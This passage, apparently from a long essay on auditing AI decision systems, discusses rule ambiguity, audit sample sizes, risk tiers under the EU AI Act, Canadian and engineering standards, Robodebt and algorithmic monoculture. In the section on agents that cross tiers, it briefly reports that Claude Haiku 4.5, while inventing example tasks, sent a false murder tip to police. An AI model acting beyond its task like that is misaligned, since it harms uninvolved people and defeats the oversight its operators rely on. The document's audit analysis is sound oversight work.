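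In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured how often models disagree when they apply the same rule. They took 56 rules from the principles Anthropic had published for its Claude models, and asked five open models whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those 20, including a rule that replies must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85%.

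Telling the models how to read a rule, for example narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose, usually reduced the disagreement. Rewriting the rules reduced it more, at least when He and colleagues tested this on one model that they told to read each rule in 12 ways. But a rewrite can change what a rule requires. One rule originally required the model to "discourage and oppose" torture, and the revised version required it not to "promote or condone" torture. A reply that never mentions torture complies with the new rule but arguably not with the old one.

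Han and Kim tested whether clearer rules also bring models closer to human judgement. They found the parts of a scoring guide on which five models disagreed most, and had another model rewrite only those parts. When the five models rated news summaries, their agreement with each other rose from 0.58 to 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On two other sets of texts, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement. The model that rewrote the guide had no information about which interpretation the experts intended, so its version may have specified the wrong one.

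People also disagree when rules are unclear. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) discusses an answer in a Thai bar exam that left out a legal citation. Three human examiners and three models all identified the omission. One examiner gave a low mark, the other two gave high marks, and the models' marks fell in between. Replacing any of the six would not have solved the problem, because the marking rules didn't cover the omission.

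Sometimes only experienced staff know the missing part of a rule. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that models tended to err in the same direction where a scoring guide relied on unwritten habits, such as comparing a language learner's essay with those of other learners. The study could not rule out other causes, including a tendency to avoid top marks. If unwritten habits are the cause, adding models to a panel won't help, because they all lack the same information.

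An auditor can look for ambiguity in a rule before it causes trouble. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) ask many readers whether a rule permits each of a set of test cases. If a share *p* of readers say yes to a case, two readers chosen at random disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), the same formula as for two runs of the screener. The researchers tried this on 20 university speech policies. For each policy, 30 American adults judged 20 real campus controversies, and each person worked with only two policies. When a language model simulated the readers, the policies' ambiguity ranking was moderately similar to the one from human readers (a correlation of 0.48). Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy looked worked much less well, and it produced nearly the reverse of the correct order for a set of policies that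 the researchers built to sound clearer or vaguer than they were.

For the screener, the employer could have several recruiters and models apply the hiring policy to the same 50 interviews and collect the ones they disagree on. For example, an applicant might describe calming a customer she had upset herself, and the recruiters and models might disagree about whether this counts as "handling complaints". As Han and Kim recommend, people should then decide what the rule means. The employer can add the case and their decision to the policy as an example, which gives the auditor something definite to test against.

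## Whether audits should be stricter where the stakes are higher

Several recruiters might need a week of combined work to judge the same 50 interviews and settle their disagreements. An employer can justify that work when the results affect who gets a job. A retailer is unlikely to put as much work into deciding whether an email belongs under Billing or Returns.

Audit rigour covers the auditor's independence and access, the number of records she examines, how deeply she tests them and how often she comes back. The argument for scaling it to the stakes has four premises:

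1. Audit effort is limited, so effort spent on one application isn't available for another.
2. Undetected faults cost more in high-stakes applications.
3. Extra rigour prevents some of that cost.
4. People can rank applications by their stakes before anything goes wrong.

If all four are true, audits should be stricter where the stakes are higher. All four are roughly true, but "stakes" can mean the harm from one fault or the total harm from all faults, and the two meanings can give different answers about which audits those are.

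### Where an hour of auditing prevents the most harm

Audit effort is limited. Caputo reports that American federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them (about 12%) as "high-impact". If one audit took one person a month, auditing every use would take about 300 person-years, compared with 37 for the high-impact uses alone. Language models reduce the work of reading records, but people still have to check what the models flag.

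The cost of undetected faults depends on how many there are as well as how bad each one is. Here are invented figures for two of the hypothetical applications:

| | Email sorter | Dose adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a month | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that are faulty | 1% | 0.1% |
| Faulty decisions a month | 10,000 | 1 |
| Average cost of a fault | €2 | €500,000 |
| Monthly loss | €20,000 | €500,000 |

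The €500,000 is an average over many faulty doses that do little harm and a few that kill. On these figures, dosing deserves more attention by either measure. But if a misrouted email cost €50, perhaps because some customers never come back, the email sorter would lose €500,000 a month too. Ranking the two applications by their worst single error would not show that their monthly losses were equal.

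Equal losses still don't justify equal effort. Suppose a reader sees each record before anyone acts on it and corrects every fault. In an hour she can read 30 emails, which prevents €15 of harm on average, even at €50 a fault (30 × 1% × €50). Her wages would probably exceed that, so the retailer would lose money on every hour she spent reading emails. In the same hour she could read four dose records and prevent €2,000 of harm on average (4 × 0.1% × €500,000).

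Auditors should therefore spend each hour where it prevents the most harm, and stop when an hour costs more than it saves. Other safeguards affect how much an hour saves. If pharmacists already stop nine in ten of the faulty doses, the remaining loss is €50,000 a month and an hour of the reader's time saves €200. That is still a good use of her time, but it saves only a tenth of what the adviser's fault rate alone would suggest.

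### How many records an auditor needs

If a share *f* of decisions is faulty, a random sample of *n* records contains no faults with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one, the auditor needs

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*).

| Share of decisions that are faulty | Records needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (email sorter) | 299 | 10 hours at 2 minutes each |
| 0.1% (dose adviser) | 2,995 | 749 hours at 15 minutes each |

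These numbers hold only if the auditor recognises every fault she examines. If she recognises only 90% of them, she needs 332 and 3,328 records. The numbers also depend on a large supply of records, but the dose adviser produces only 1,000 a month. If one of those is faulty, she has to read 950 to have a 95% chance of finding it, so she might as well read them all.

The formula doesn't include the harm a fault causes. The dose adviser needs the larger sample because its faults are rarer, and a dangerous system that got 5% of its decisions wrong would need only 59 records. The stakes matter when the auditor decides how low a fault rate she must detect. A sample of 299 records with no faults suggests that the true rate is below about 1%. That might satisfy the retailer, but for the dose adviser a 1% fault rate would mean ten bad doses and a €5 million loss every month.

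Each extra batch of records also adds less to the chance of finding a fault than the one before. With a 1% fault rate, the first 100 records have a 63% chance of including a fault. The next 100 raise this to 87%, and another 100 to 95%. A small audit of a low-stakes system can therefore be more worthwhile than the last few hours of a very large audit elsewhere.

An audit after the fact usually can't undo the decisions it examines, so it is useful mainly for finding causes that would have produced more faults. This can favour auditing the email sorter. Suppose one software bug causes 2,000 of its 10,000 monthly errors, at €50 each. An auditor who reads 1,497 random emails, which takes about 50 hours, has a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 2,000 errors. If she can trace the bug from one example, she saves on average about €1,900 per hour of reading in the first month, and the saving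 recurs every month. The first month's saving is nearly as much per hour as that of the reader who checks doses in advance.

### Whether more checking prevents harm

Extra checks can also achieve very little. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports the team's second experiment in Gujarat, which tested the state pollution regulator's own inspections rather than private audits. The regulator raised its inspection rate to the legal minimum at a randomly chosen group of plants. Those plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution limits. Yet they obeyed the limits only slightly more often, and their average emissions did not fall significantly.

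The explanation seems to be poor targeting. Officials normally choose to visit the plants they suspect of being the dirtiest. The extra inspections did not depend on those suspicions, and the regulator found no more extreme polluters (plants emitting at least five times the limit) in the group that received them than in the other group. The regulator largely reserves costly penalties for extreme polluters, so the other plants had little to fear from an extra visit. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the average inspection imposed about half as much cost on a plant in the group with extra visits as it did elsewhere. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2014, they estimated that inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

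These estimates depend partly on a statistical model, because the researchers randomised the extra inspections but not the officials' own choices. They still support concentrating effort where the harm is likely to be greatest. But officials used local knowledge to pick individual plants, and a fixed tier for a whole industry doesn't reflect that knowledge. Auditors of interview screeners might similarly start with the vendors that receive the most complaints or have just changed their models.

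Random checks are still necessary. The 2014 version also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, so some very dirty plants presumably escaped suspicion. An auditor who examines only suspicious systems, or reads only flagged records, can't estimate how many problems she misses among the rest. The experiment also shows that the regulator must be willing to act on what it finds. Doubling the number of audits will do little to reduce faults if nobody penalises or repairs a faulty screener.

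### The tiers of the EU's AI Act

Several legal and technical schemes already rank applications in advance. The EU's AI Act does so mainly by intended use. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation 2026/1744, amended the Act and postponed its high-risk rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the EU published the regulation on 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later. The tiers now look like this:

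| Tier | Example | Assessment before sale | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | Social scoring | None, since nobody may sell it | 2 February 2025 (some newer bans: 2 December 2026) |
| High-risk: biometrics | Remote face recognition | By the maker or an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk: other listed uses | Interview screener | By the maker | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk: regulated products | Dose adviser, if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment | Whatever the product law requires | 2 August 2028 |
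| Transparency duties only | Customer-service chatbot | None | 2 August 2026 |
| Everything else | Email sorter | None | No specific duties |

The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who must assess a high-risk system. For most listed uses, including employment, the maker assesses its own system, without an outsider, through a procedure called internal control. Under the European Union's *Annex VI*, the maker checks its quality-management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that the system's design and monitoring match the documentation.

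Biometric systems can face a stricter rule. The maker may choose between internal control and a notified body (an outside assessor) if it has fully applied the EU's harmonised technical standards, or common specifications issued by the Commission. It must use a notified body if neither exists, or if it has followed the standards only in part.

Makers of regulated products that contain AI follow the assessment procedure in the product's own law. The new regulation adds that a maker need not choose an outside assessment just because its product contains high-risk AI. If the product law lets makers avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards, they may do so only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. This will probably make little difference to the dose adviser, because under the EU's medical-device rules, software belongs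 in the highest risk class if the decisions it informs could cause a death, and a notified body must assess it.

The interview screener is therefore officially high-risk, but its vendor can approve it without outside review. The Commission can extend notified-body assessment to employment and the other listed uses. It must first consider how well internal control is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity, so the shortage of auditors may keep the requirement weaker than the risk alone would justify.

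Makers can usually choose their notified body, too. Ghanem and Al-Bander give notified bodies the top grade for principal independence, but grade 2 seems closer when the maker chooses and pays. The main exception to this choice is biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions, where a public authority acts as the notified body. The 2026 regulation adds another for companies that build both a general-purpose model and the system based on it. If such a system needs outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for it and delegates the work to a notified body. The maker then has no choice of notified body, as in Gujarat, but still pays it directly. Regulated products are exempt from this change, so it will mainly affect biometrics.

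The postponement also exempts more systems, because a system already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor could release a screener in November 2027 and avoid the rules for as long as it made no such change. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

All of these assessments take place before the system goes on sale, and any substantial modification requires a new one. Makers must keep monitoring high-risk systems in use, but Article 43 doesn't require anyone to sample decision records.

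### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government ranks its own systems with a questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers software that makes, or helps officials make, decisions affecting people's legal rights or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that weighted questions about the system's design, algorithm, data, impact and type of decision produce a score, which determines one of four levels. These were the main differences in the version that applied until June 2025:

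| Level | Typical effects | Who may make the final decision | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | The system | None |
| II | Probably reversible, short-term | The system | None |
| III | Hard to reverse, ongoing | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Irreversible, permanent | A person | The Treasury Board |

Every system above Level I needs peer review. At Level II, the department must consult at least one qualified expert, such as an academic, a specialist from another public body or a hired contractor. At Level IV, it must consult at least two experts. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into use. Alternatively, it can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

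This scheme makes reviews stricter in several ways at once, but the department being reviewed selects the reviewers. However, if a department buys proprietary software, the directive requires the government to keep the right to test it for an audit and to let outsiders test it too. An employer that rents interview-screening software would benefit from the same clause in its contract.

The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing, monitoring, transparency and the accountability of senior officials. Peer review still takes place before the system makes any real decisions. After that, the directive relies on scheduled monitoring by the department itself.

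### Safety standards for machinery and aircraft

Engineers have scaled independence to risk for decades. IEC 61508 is an international standard for safety systems that rely on electronics, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a system that rarely has to act, SIL 1 allows it to fail up to one time in ten when needed, and SIL 4 at most one time in 10,000. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* gives the independence required of the assessor:

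| Level | Minimum | Preferred, where different |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Independent person | |
| SIL 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| SIL 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| SIL 4 | Independent organisation | |

An "independent organisation" may be part of the developers' own company if its management and resources are separate from theirs, according to guidance quoted in Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*. A small firm, however, may have to look outside the company even for an independent person. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) warns that many companies discover too late that their assessor is already part of the project team. Intertek sells independent assessments, but its advice to plan the assessor's independence from the start is sensible.

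The methods also become stricter. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* reproduces a table that requires each step of development to be documented at every level. The required effectiveness of the documentation is low at SIL 1 and 2, medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. Assessors still only spot-check the main documents and interview staff, which typically takes one or two people a few days to prepare and another day or two on site. A related standard for the process industries requires them to assess the system before start-up and again at regular intervals, for example every five years.

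Aviation has a similar scale for software. DO-178C, the guidance that developers follow to get aircraft software approved, assigns each program a level according to the worst effect of its failure. *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes the top category as one that could involve multiple deaths and the loss of the aircraft. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for such software, lists the number of objectives at each level:

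| Level | Effect of failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

For example, DO-178C requires tests to exercise every statement in the program at Level C and both outcomes of every decision at Level B. At Level A, tests must also show that each condition within a decision can independently change the decision's outcome. Higher levels require independence for more objectives. Ansys' *What is DO-178C?* defines independence as verification by someone who did not produce the item.

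Rigour doesn't rise evenly with harm here. The largest increases are from 0 to 26 objectives and from 26 to 62, while software whose failure would be catastrophic must meet only two more objectives than software whose failure would be hazardous. Developers must therefore meet nearly all the objectives once a failure could do serious damage. A similar approach might suit AI audits, because it makes an exact ranking of the most dangerous systems less important. However, the precedent is limited because engineers can list what a valve controller might do wrong much more easily than what a language model might, and because neither industry has randomly assigned levels to measure how much the tiers contribute to safety.

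### Minimum grades for each tier

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose something similar for audits of AI agents, with a minimum grade on each of their three scales of independence:

| Tier | Principal | Substrate | Evidence | What this could mean in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 1 | 1 | 1 | The retailer's second team, a different model version, ordinary logs |
| High-risk | 2 | 2 | 2 | A hired firm, another company's model, tamper-evident logs |
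| Safety-critical | 3 | 2 | 3 | An auditor appointed by a regulator, another company's model, records from attested hardware |

Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations show that fixed thresholds can rank audits wrongly, because they don't allow strength on one scale to make up for weakness on another. An internal team with grades of 1, 3 and 2 fails the high-risk minimum but has a better worst case than an audit that just meets it. A hired firm with grades of 2, 3 and 2 falls short of the safety-critical minimum on two scales, but its worst case is 77.3%, compared with 50.9% for an audit that just meets the minimum. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore call the minimums placeholders until experiments with planted faults can provide better ones.

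These reversals depend on the generous assumption, discussed earlier, about the top substrate grade. Without that assumption, the internal team and the hired firm both do worse than the minimum standard they fail, as they should. The thresholds may therefore be sounder than the main calculation suggests, but only measurements can settle whether they are.

The value of the top evidence grade depends on whether the auditor is worried about records being invented before they are logged. The four faults in the main calculation don't include this one, so the top grade adds nothing there. If it is included, any audit with an evidence grade of 2 or lower, including the high-risk minimum, has a worst case of zero. A hospital facing a lawsuit might have a motive to invent a dose record, but a retailer seems to have little reason to invent a misrouted email, so attested hardware would be a waste of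 money for the retailer.

### Many small harms

Audit standards based only on the worst single error can miss a system that does moderate harm to a very large number of people. Australia's Robodebt scheme is an example, although it used simple automation and not AI. Between 2015 and 2019, the government looked for benefit overpayments by spreading people's annual income evenly across the year, even though entitlement depended on what they earned in each fortnight.

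Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and claim benefits in the second half. Averaging would spread her earnings evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, so she would appear to have concealed A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. If she couldn't prove otherwise, often with payslips several years old, she could receive a demand for repayment.

In 2021 Justice Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,100 each. It had collected about A$751 million of this. A Royal Commission heard evidence of suicides among the people affected, and in 2023 it called the Robodebt scheme "crude and cruel".

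An official using a scale like Canada's might have put each debt at Level II, because the government can refund money. That ranking would be wrong, but the mistake doesn't undermine the case for proportionality. The total loss was enormous, and a few thousand dollars is a lot for someone on benefits. A tier should therefore reflect how many people are affected and how well they can absorb the loss, as well as the size of a typical error.

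Auditing Robodebt wouldn't have required a large sample either. If only one debt in five was wrong, a random sample of 14 would have had a 95% chance of including a wrong one. But to recognise the error, the auditor would have had to know that averaging income was unlawful. Government lawyers had raised this problem in 2014, before the scheme began. Robodebt needed an independent reviewer who could publish the lawyers' advice or stop the scheme much more than it needed a larger sample.

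Adding up small harms also raises a philosophical difficulty. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a worker receiving painful electric shocks at a television station. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers, and Scanlon argues that we should rescue him however many are watching. On that view, 10,000 delayed emails can't outweigh one fatal dose, whatever the totals in euros. Someone who agrees would give the dose adviser priority over the email sorter whenever the two conflict. Robodebt would still rank high, because it seriously harmed many of its victims individually.

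### Who assigns the tier

Most schemes let organisations make the first assessment of their own tier, and organisations have an incentive to choose a lower one. Canadian departments complete their own questionnaires. In New York, employers decide whether the city's hiring-audit law covers their software. Under the EU's AI Act, the maker of a system for a listed use can declare that it isn't high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption isn't available for systems that profile people, so it probably doesn't cover the screener.

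Makers who use the exemption must document their assessment and register the system. Under the European Union's 2026 regulation, they no longer have to include a short summary of their reasons in the registration. Regulators can still ask for the documentation, but journalists and rejected applicants will find it harder to spot a doubtful claim.

Self-classification may still be the only practical way to start, since no regulator could rank every system itself. Some checks on it need few resources. Canada requires departments to publish their results, and the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* specifies that carrying out the required safeguards doesn't lower a project's level. Otherwise a department could promise that a person would check each decision, get a lower level for the project and then drop the check. A regulator could also reassess a random selection of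 low-tier systems. If 5% were in the wrong tier, reassessing 59 would give it a 95% chance of finding at least one, and a penalty for understating risk would discourage others from doing so.

### Agents that cross tiers

A general-purpose agent may both sort email and summarise job applications. No single risk tier suits both tasks, and putting the agent in the highest one would mean auditing its email work as strictly as its hiring work. The AI Act deals with this partly by making anyone who repurposes a system for a high-risk use responsible for it as the provider. The original maker normally has to help with documentation and testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That exception might leave an employer responsible for a system it can't properly examine.

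An agent can also enter a higher tier without anyone intending it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for web pages when it sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. A tier based on that seemingly harmless task would have been far too low.

The best reply is to assign tiers to actions as well as systems. A fixed rule could send a record for stricter review whenever an agent submits a form to a public authority, moves money or touches a medical or employment file. Decision records make this possible if they log each action and the software the agent called. The rule will miss some dangerous actions, so the auditor also needs to check a random sample of the remaining records.

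The same problem arises on a smaller scale in ordinary systems. Most of the retailer's emails concern refunds and deliveries, but one might report that a cot has collapsed with a baby in it. Leaving that email in the wrong queue for a day could be far more serious than many hiring errors. The retailer could have software search all one million emails for words such as "injured" or "fire" and have people check where the sorter sent the matches.

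### People in the low tiers

Scaling audits to the stakes gives a customer whose complaint goes missing less protection than a hospital patient, and she might object that her case deserves a fair hearing too. The law doesn't usually promise equal protection. Canada's directive states that the law requires more procedural fairness for more significant decisions. But the customer still has some claim to protection. DO-178C's lack of objectives for Level E software makes sense only because failures at that level don't affect safety at all.

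Average losses can also hide an unfair distribution. Suppose the sorter misroutes 1% of emails overall but 20% of those in imperfect English, which make up 2% of the total. Those emails account for 40% of the errors, and the same customers may be affected every time they write. A random sample of 100 emails would contain only about two of theirs.

Every tier should therefore have a minimum audit. For the email sorter, this could be 100 random emails and another 100 from customers who write in imperfect English, which would take under seven hours a month. At a 20% error rate, the second group would contain about 20 errors, more than enough to reveal the problem. Tamper-evident logs would also help: in Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, such logs raise the worst case of the low-risk minimum from zero to 17.4% without a new auditor or a different model. Customers also need an easy way to reach a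 person when their complaint gets no answer, because the audit will miss most emails.

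## Whether consistency standards should be stricter where the stakes are higher

How much inconsistency the retailer will accept from its email sorter is a separate question from how demanding the audit should be. However many records an auditor reads, someone has to tell her the limit. Suppose the interview screener's employer allows up to 10% of applicants to get a different result when the screener scores their interviews again. An outside auditor with full access rescores all 10,000 interviews, finds that 960 results change, and correctly reports that the employer meets its standard. The audit was strict, but the standard still let 960 people's results depend on which run counted. A hospital could make the opposite mistake by requiring identical doses every time but never checking that it gets them.

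A stricter standard takes more work to check. If the limit drops from 1% to 0.1%, the auditor needs about ten times as many decisions, just as in the search for faulty decisions, and here she also has to rerun each one.

### Why higher stakes might call for more consistency

People tend to plan more around decisions when more is at stake. An applicant who meets an employer's published criteria may turn down other work, while a customer plans very little around which queue her email joins. Unequal treatment also seems to wrong people, and their complaint is more serious when they lose out on a job. Finally, inconsistency can reveal errors. If an AI dose adviser recommends 80 mg on one run and 40 mg on the next from the same record, at least one answer is wrong, and a reviewer can see this without knowing the right dose.

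Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor, dispute the first two reasons as applied to private employers and lenders. They accept that an applicant may have a claim against an employer that announces criteria and then ignores them, but they say the claim comes from the announcement, not from a general right to predictable decisions. They also argue that a tool that treats similar applicants differently usually just serves the employer poorly, which doesn't in itself wrong the applicants. This argument is more convincing for an employer than for a hospital, which owes every patient competent care, and neither argument affects the third reason, which doesn't depend on anyone's rights.

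A vendor can easily hide inconsistency by storing a system's first answer to each input and returning it whenever the same input arrives. The system would then be perfectly repeatable, but its decisions would be no better, and the auditor would lose her evidence that some of them were close to random. A repeatability standard should therefore apply to fresh runs, with any stored answers switched off.

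### What to demand of each application

The case for stricter standards at higher stakes is strongest for repeatability and for compliance with a written rule. If an AI system recommends different doses when it is run twice on the same case, a pharmacist should work out the dose herself, but nobody would rewrite an email by hand because its wording changed between runs.

The need for invariance depends less on the stakes. Even an email sorter shouldn't serve customers worse because of their names, and the dose adviser should give the same answer whether a patient's weight is entered as 80 kg or 176 pounds. But invariance is of little use unless the decision also changes when a relevant feature does, since an adviser that recommended 80 mg to everyone would pass every invariance test.

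Treating similar cases alike matters most for the hiring screener, because its applicants compete with one another. If the vendor installs a stricter version halfway through a vacancy, the people who applied late are at a disadvantage. Patients don't compete for doses, so each needs only the right dose, and if the dosing adviser recommends it, similar patients will get similar doses.

These demands would be a reasonable starting point, though the numbers are only illustrative:

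| | Email sorter | Interview screener | Dose adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Same queue on 97% of reruns | Same result on five runs, or a recruiter decides | Same rounded dose on five runs, or a pharmacist decides |
| Invariance | No worse service because of names or imperfect English | No effect from names, sex or spelling | No effect from surnames, units or the order of the notes |
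| Like-case consistency | Occasional checks | One version and one pass mark for each vacancy | One guideline for all patients, with medical reasons for exceptions |
| Fit between reasons and decision | No reasons needed | A reader can predict the result from the reasons | The same, and the reasons give the date of each measurement used |
| Fit with a written rule | Strict only for reports of danger | Every decision follows the hiring policy | Every dose is within the guideline's limits |

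### Consistent errors

An adviser that always used the latest recorded weight, however old, would meet the repeatability requirement and still recommend 80 mg for patient 5521 on every run.

Consistent errors also fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose two advisers each get a tenth of daily doses wrong. If the first makes its mistakes at random, a patient receives one wrong dose on average over ten days. If the second is wrong about the same tenth of patients every day, each of those patients receives ten. With a blood thinner, ten wrong doses in a row are much more dangerous than one. A consistent mistake is easier to trace and repair, though, and repairing it helps everyone it affected. A consistency standard therefore needs to be paired with an accuracy standard, checked separately for groups such as patients whose recorded weights are out of date.

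### When many employers use the same system

The problem grows if one system serves a whole industry, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. Creel and Hellman think arbitrary decisions become a moral problem at this scale. If every employer uses the same screener, the same quirk excludes an applicant everywhere. Excluding someone from so much of working life needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. Even a rule that serves employers well might not justify so much harm. They therefore want to reduce this uniformity, for example by having software choose at random, for each decision, among several versions that are about equally accurate.

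The best evidence that this exclusion happens comes from pymetrics, a vendor that scored applicants on how they played online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. The software recommended against 41.8% of applications on average. If its decisions had been independent and every job had that same rate, about 3% of people who applied for four jobs would have failed the screening for all four (0.418⁴). The actual share was 10%. Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4% failed every time, compared with about one in 6,000 by the same rough calculation. The paper's own comparison, which allowed for differences between jobs, also found that significantly more people failed every time than chance would produce.

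Part of the explanation is that pymetrics reused each applicant's game results for any application in the next 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one company. The researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But when they simulated people applying for a realistic range of jobs, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

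Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and the rejections were consistent with independent decisions. The contrast is weaker than it looks because the invented applicants were designed to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ, and a weak applicant will fail often under any system. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) gives the example of someone who wants to work as a lawyer but hasn't passed the bar exam. The pymetrics data don't show how many of the people who failed everywhere would have done the jobs well.

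In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply to Creel and Hellman that a shared system doesn't reduce the number of jobs. If two employers each hire one of three applicants, one person is left out whether the employers rank them differently or identically, since with identical rankings the second employer hires the runner-up. When every ranking is equally likely, each applicant has a one-in-three chance of being left out either way. Hedden and Raghavan are right about the total, but Creel and Hellman are concerned with who is left out and for how long. Hedden and Raghavan expect a decent system to update its rankings as people gain experience, which is reasonable, but an applicant whose game results stay on file for 330 days has to wait most of a year.

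They also consider the philosopher John Broome's view that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it. They answer that applicants have unequal claims because some are better qualified. That seems right for most pairs of applicants. But when equally accurate versions of a screener disagree about an applicant, nobody can say with much confidence that her claim is weaker, so choosing a version at random looks fairer.

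Hedden and Raghavan find a different objection more persuasive, which is that a shared system wastes information. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a group of decision-makers can do worse with a shared algorithm even if it is more accurate than the ones they would otherwise use. A small invented example shows how. Two employers each hire one of three applicants, and one applicant is clearly the best:

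| | Ranks her first | Ranks her second | Ranks her last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each employer's own screener | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Shared screener | 70% | 10% | 20% |

With the shared screener, she gets a job unless it ranks her last, so her chance is 80%. With separate screeners, the first employer hires her 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second compares her with one remaining rival and prefers her 65% of the time (60% plus half of 10%). Her overall chance is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.65, or 86%. The second employer can correct the first one's mistake only if its screener doesn't make the same mistake. Hedden and Raghavan note that combining many algorithms into one could recover this advantage, but they doubt that doing so is practical.

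Consistency standards in hiring should apply within a single vacancy, not across an industry. Each employer could randomly choose one of several equally accurate versions of a screening model, record the choice, and use that version for every applicant. An auditor could then replay any decision, and an applicant whom one version undervalues would have a real second chance elsewhere. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) cites evidence that people strongly dislike deliberate randomness in automated decisions, so employers might have trouble defending this practice in public. Similar variation between hospitals would be undesirable for doses, because it would only give some patients worse ones.

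### What a stability requirement costs

*When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) measured what happens when a screener may act only if its decision is stable. A language model wrote three wordings of each interview answer for jobs in software engineering, customer support and operations, and another step judged whether the wordings were equivalent. An evaluator then looked for evidence of three requirements in each answer. It recommended advancing the applicant if it found good evidence for all three, rejecting the applicant if it found clear evidence of bad practice, and deferring otherwise. The full method also checked that the quoted evidence appeared in the answer and that the recommendation was stable. If three equivalent wordings didn't all lead to the same recommendation to advance or reject, the method withheld all three recommendations.

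On 216 answers that Alsayed had held back for the final test, the results were:

| Method | Answers it acted on | Disagreement with the reference, where it acted |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 71.30% | 1.95% |
| Evidence-based | 92.59% | 4.50% |
| Evidence and quotation check | 90.28% | 4.10% |
| Full method, with stability check | 85.19% | 3.80% |

The stability check withheld 11 recommendations, ten of which had agreed with the reference. All ten came from five groups in which two wordings led to "advance" and the third to "defer", so a single "defer" in each group caused the check to withhold two "advance" recommendations. A rule that accepted two matching results out of three would have kept them, but Alsayed didn't test such a rule. For a screener with 10,000 interviews a month, a similar drop from 92.59% to 85.19% would send another 740 to recruiters, who would need about 25 hours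 to read them at two minutes each.

The check performed better in an earlier validation run, where 11 of the 26 recommendations it withheld disagreed with the reference. Whether these results justify the check depends on the stakes. If the references are right and a person decides the withheld cases correctly, the check is worthwhile on the final test's results only when an error does more than ten times as much harm as an unnecessary delay. On the validation results, the error would have to do only about 1.4 times as much harm as the delay. A wrong dose will often do well over ten times as much harm. But high stakes can make delay more harmful too, and a patient with a dangerous clot may not be able to wait.

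Those references are a weak measure of correctness, because AI helped produce them and no independent experts checked them. The same family of models wrote the answers and most of the reference judgements, so both could contain the same mistakes. The 216 answers also came from only 24 scenarios, and no real applicants took part.

### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Read literally, this requires steady performance, not equal treatment of similar cases. A screener that was 99% accurate in both October and November would apparently comply, even if it was updated between those months and the new version rejected people whom the old one would have passed.

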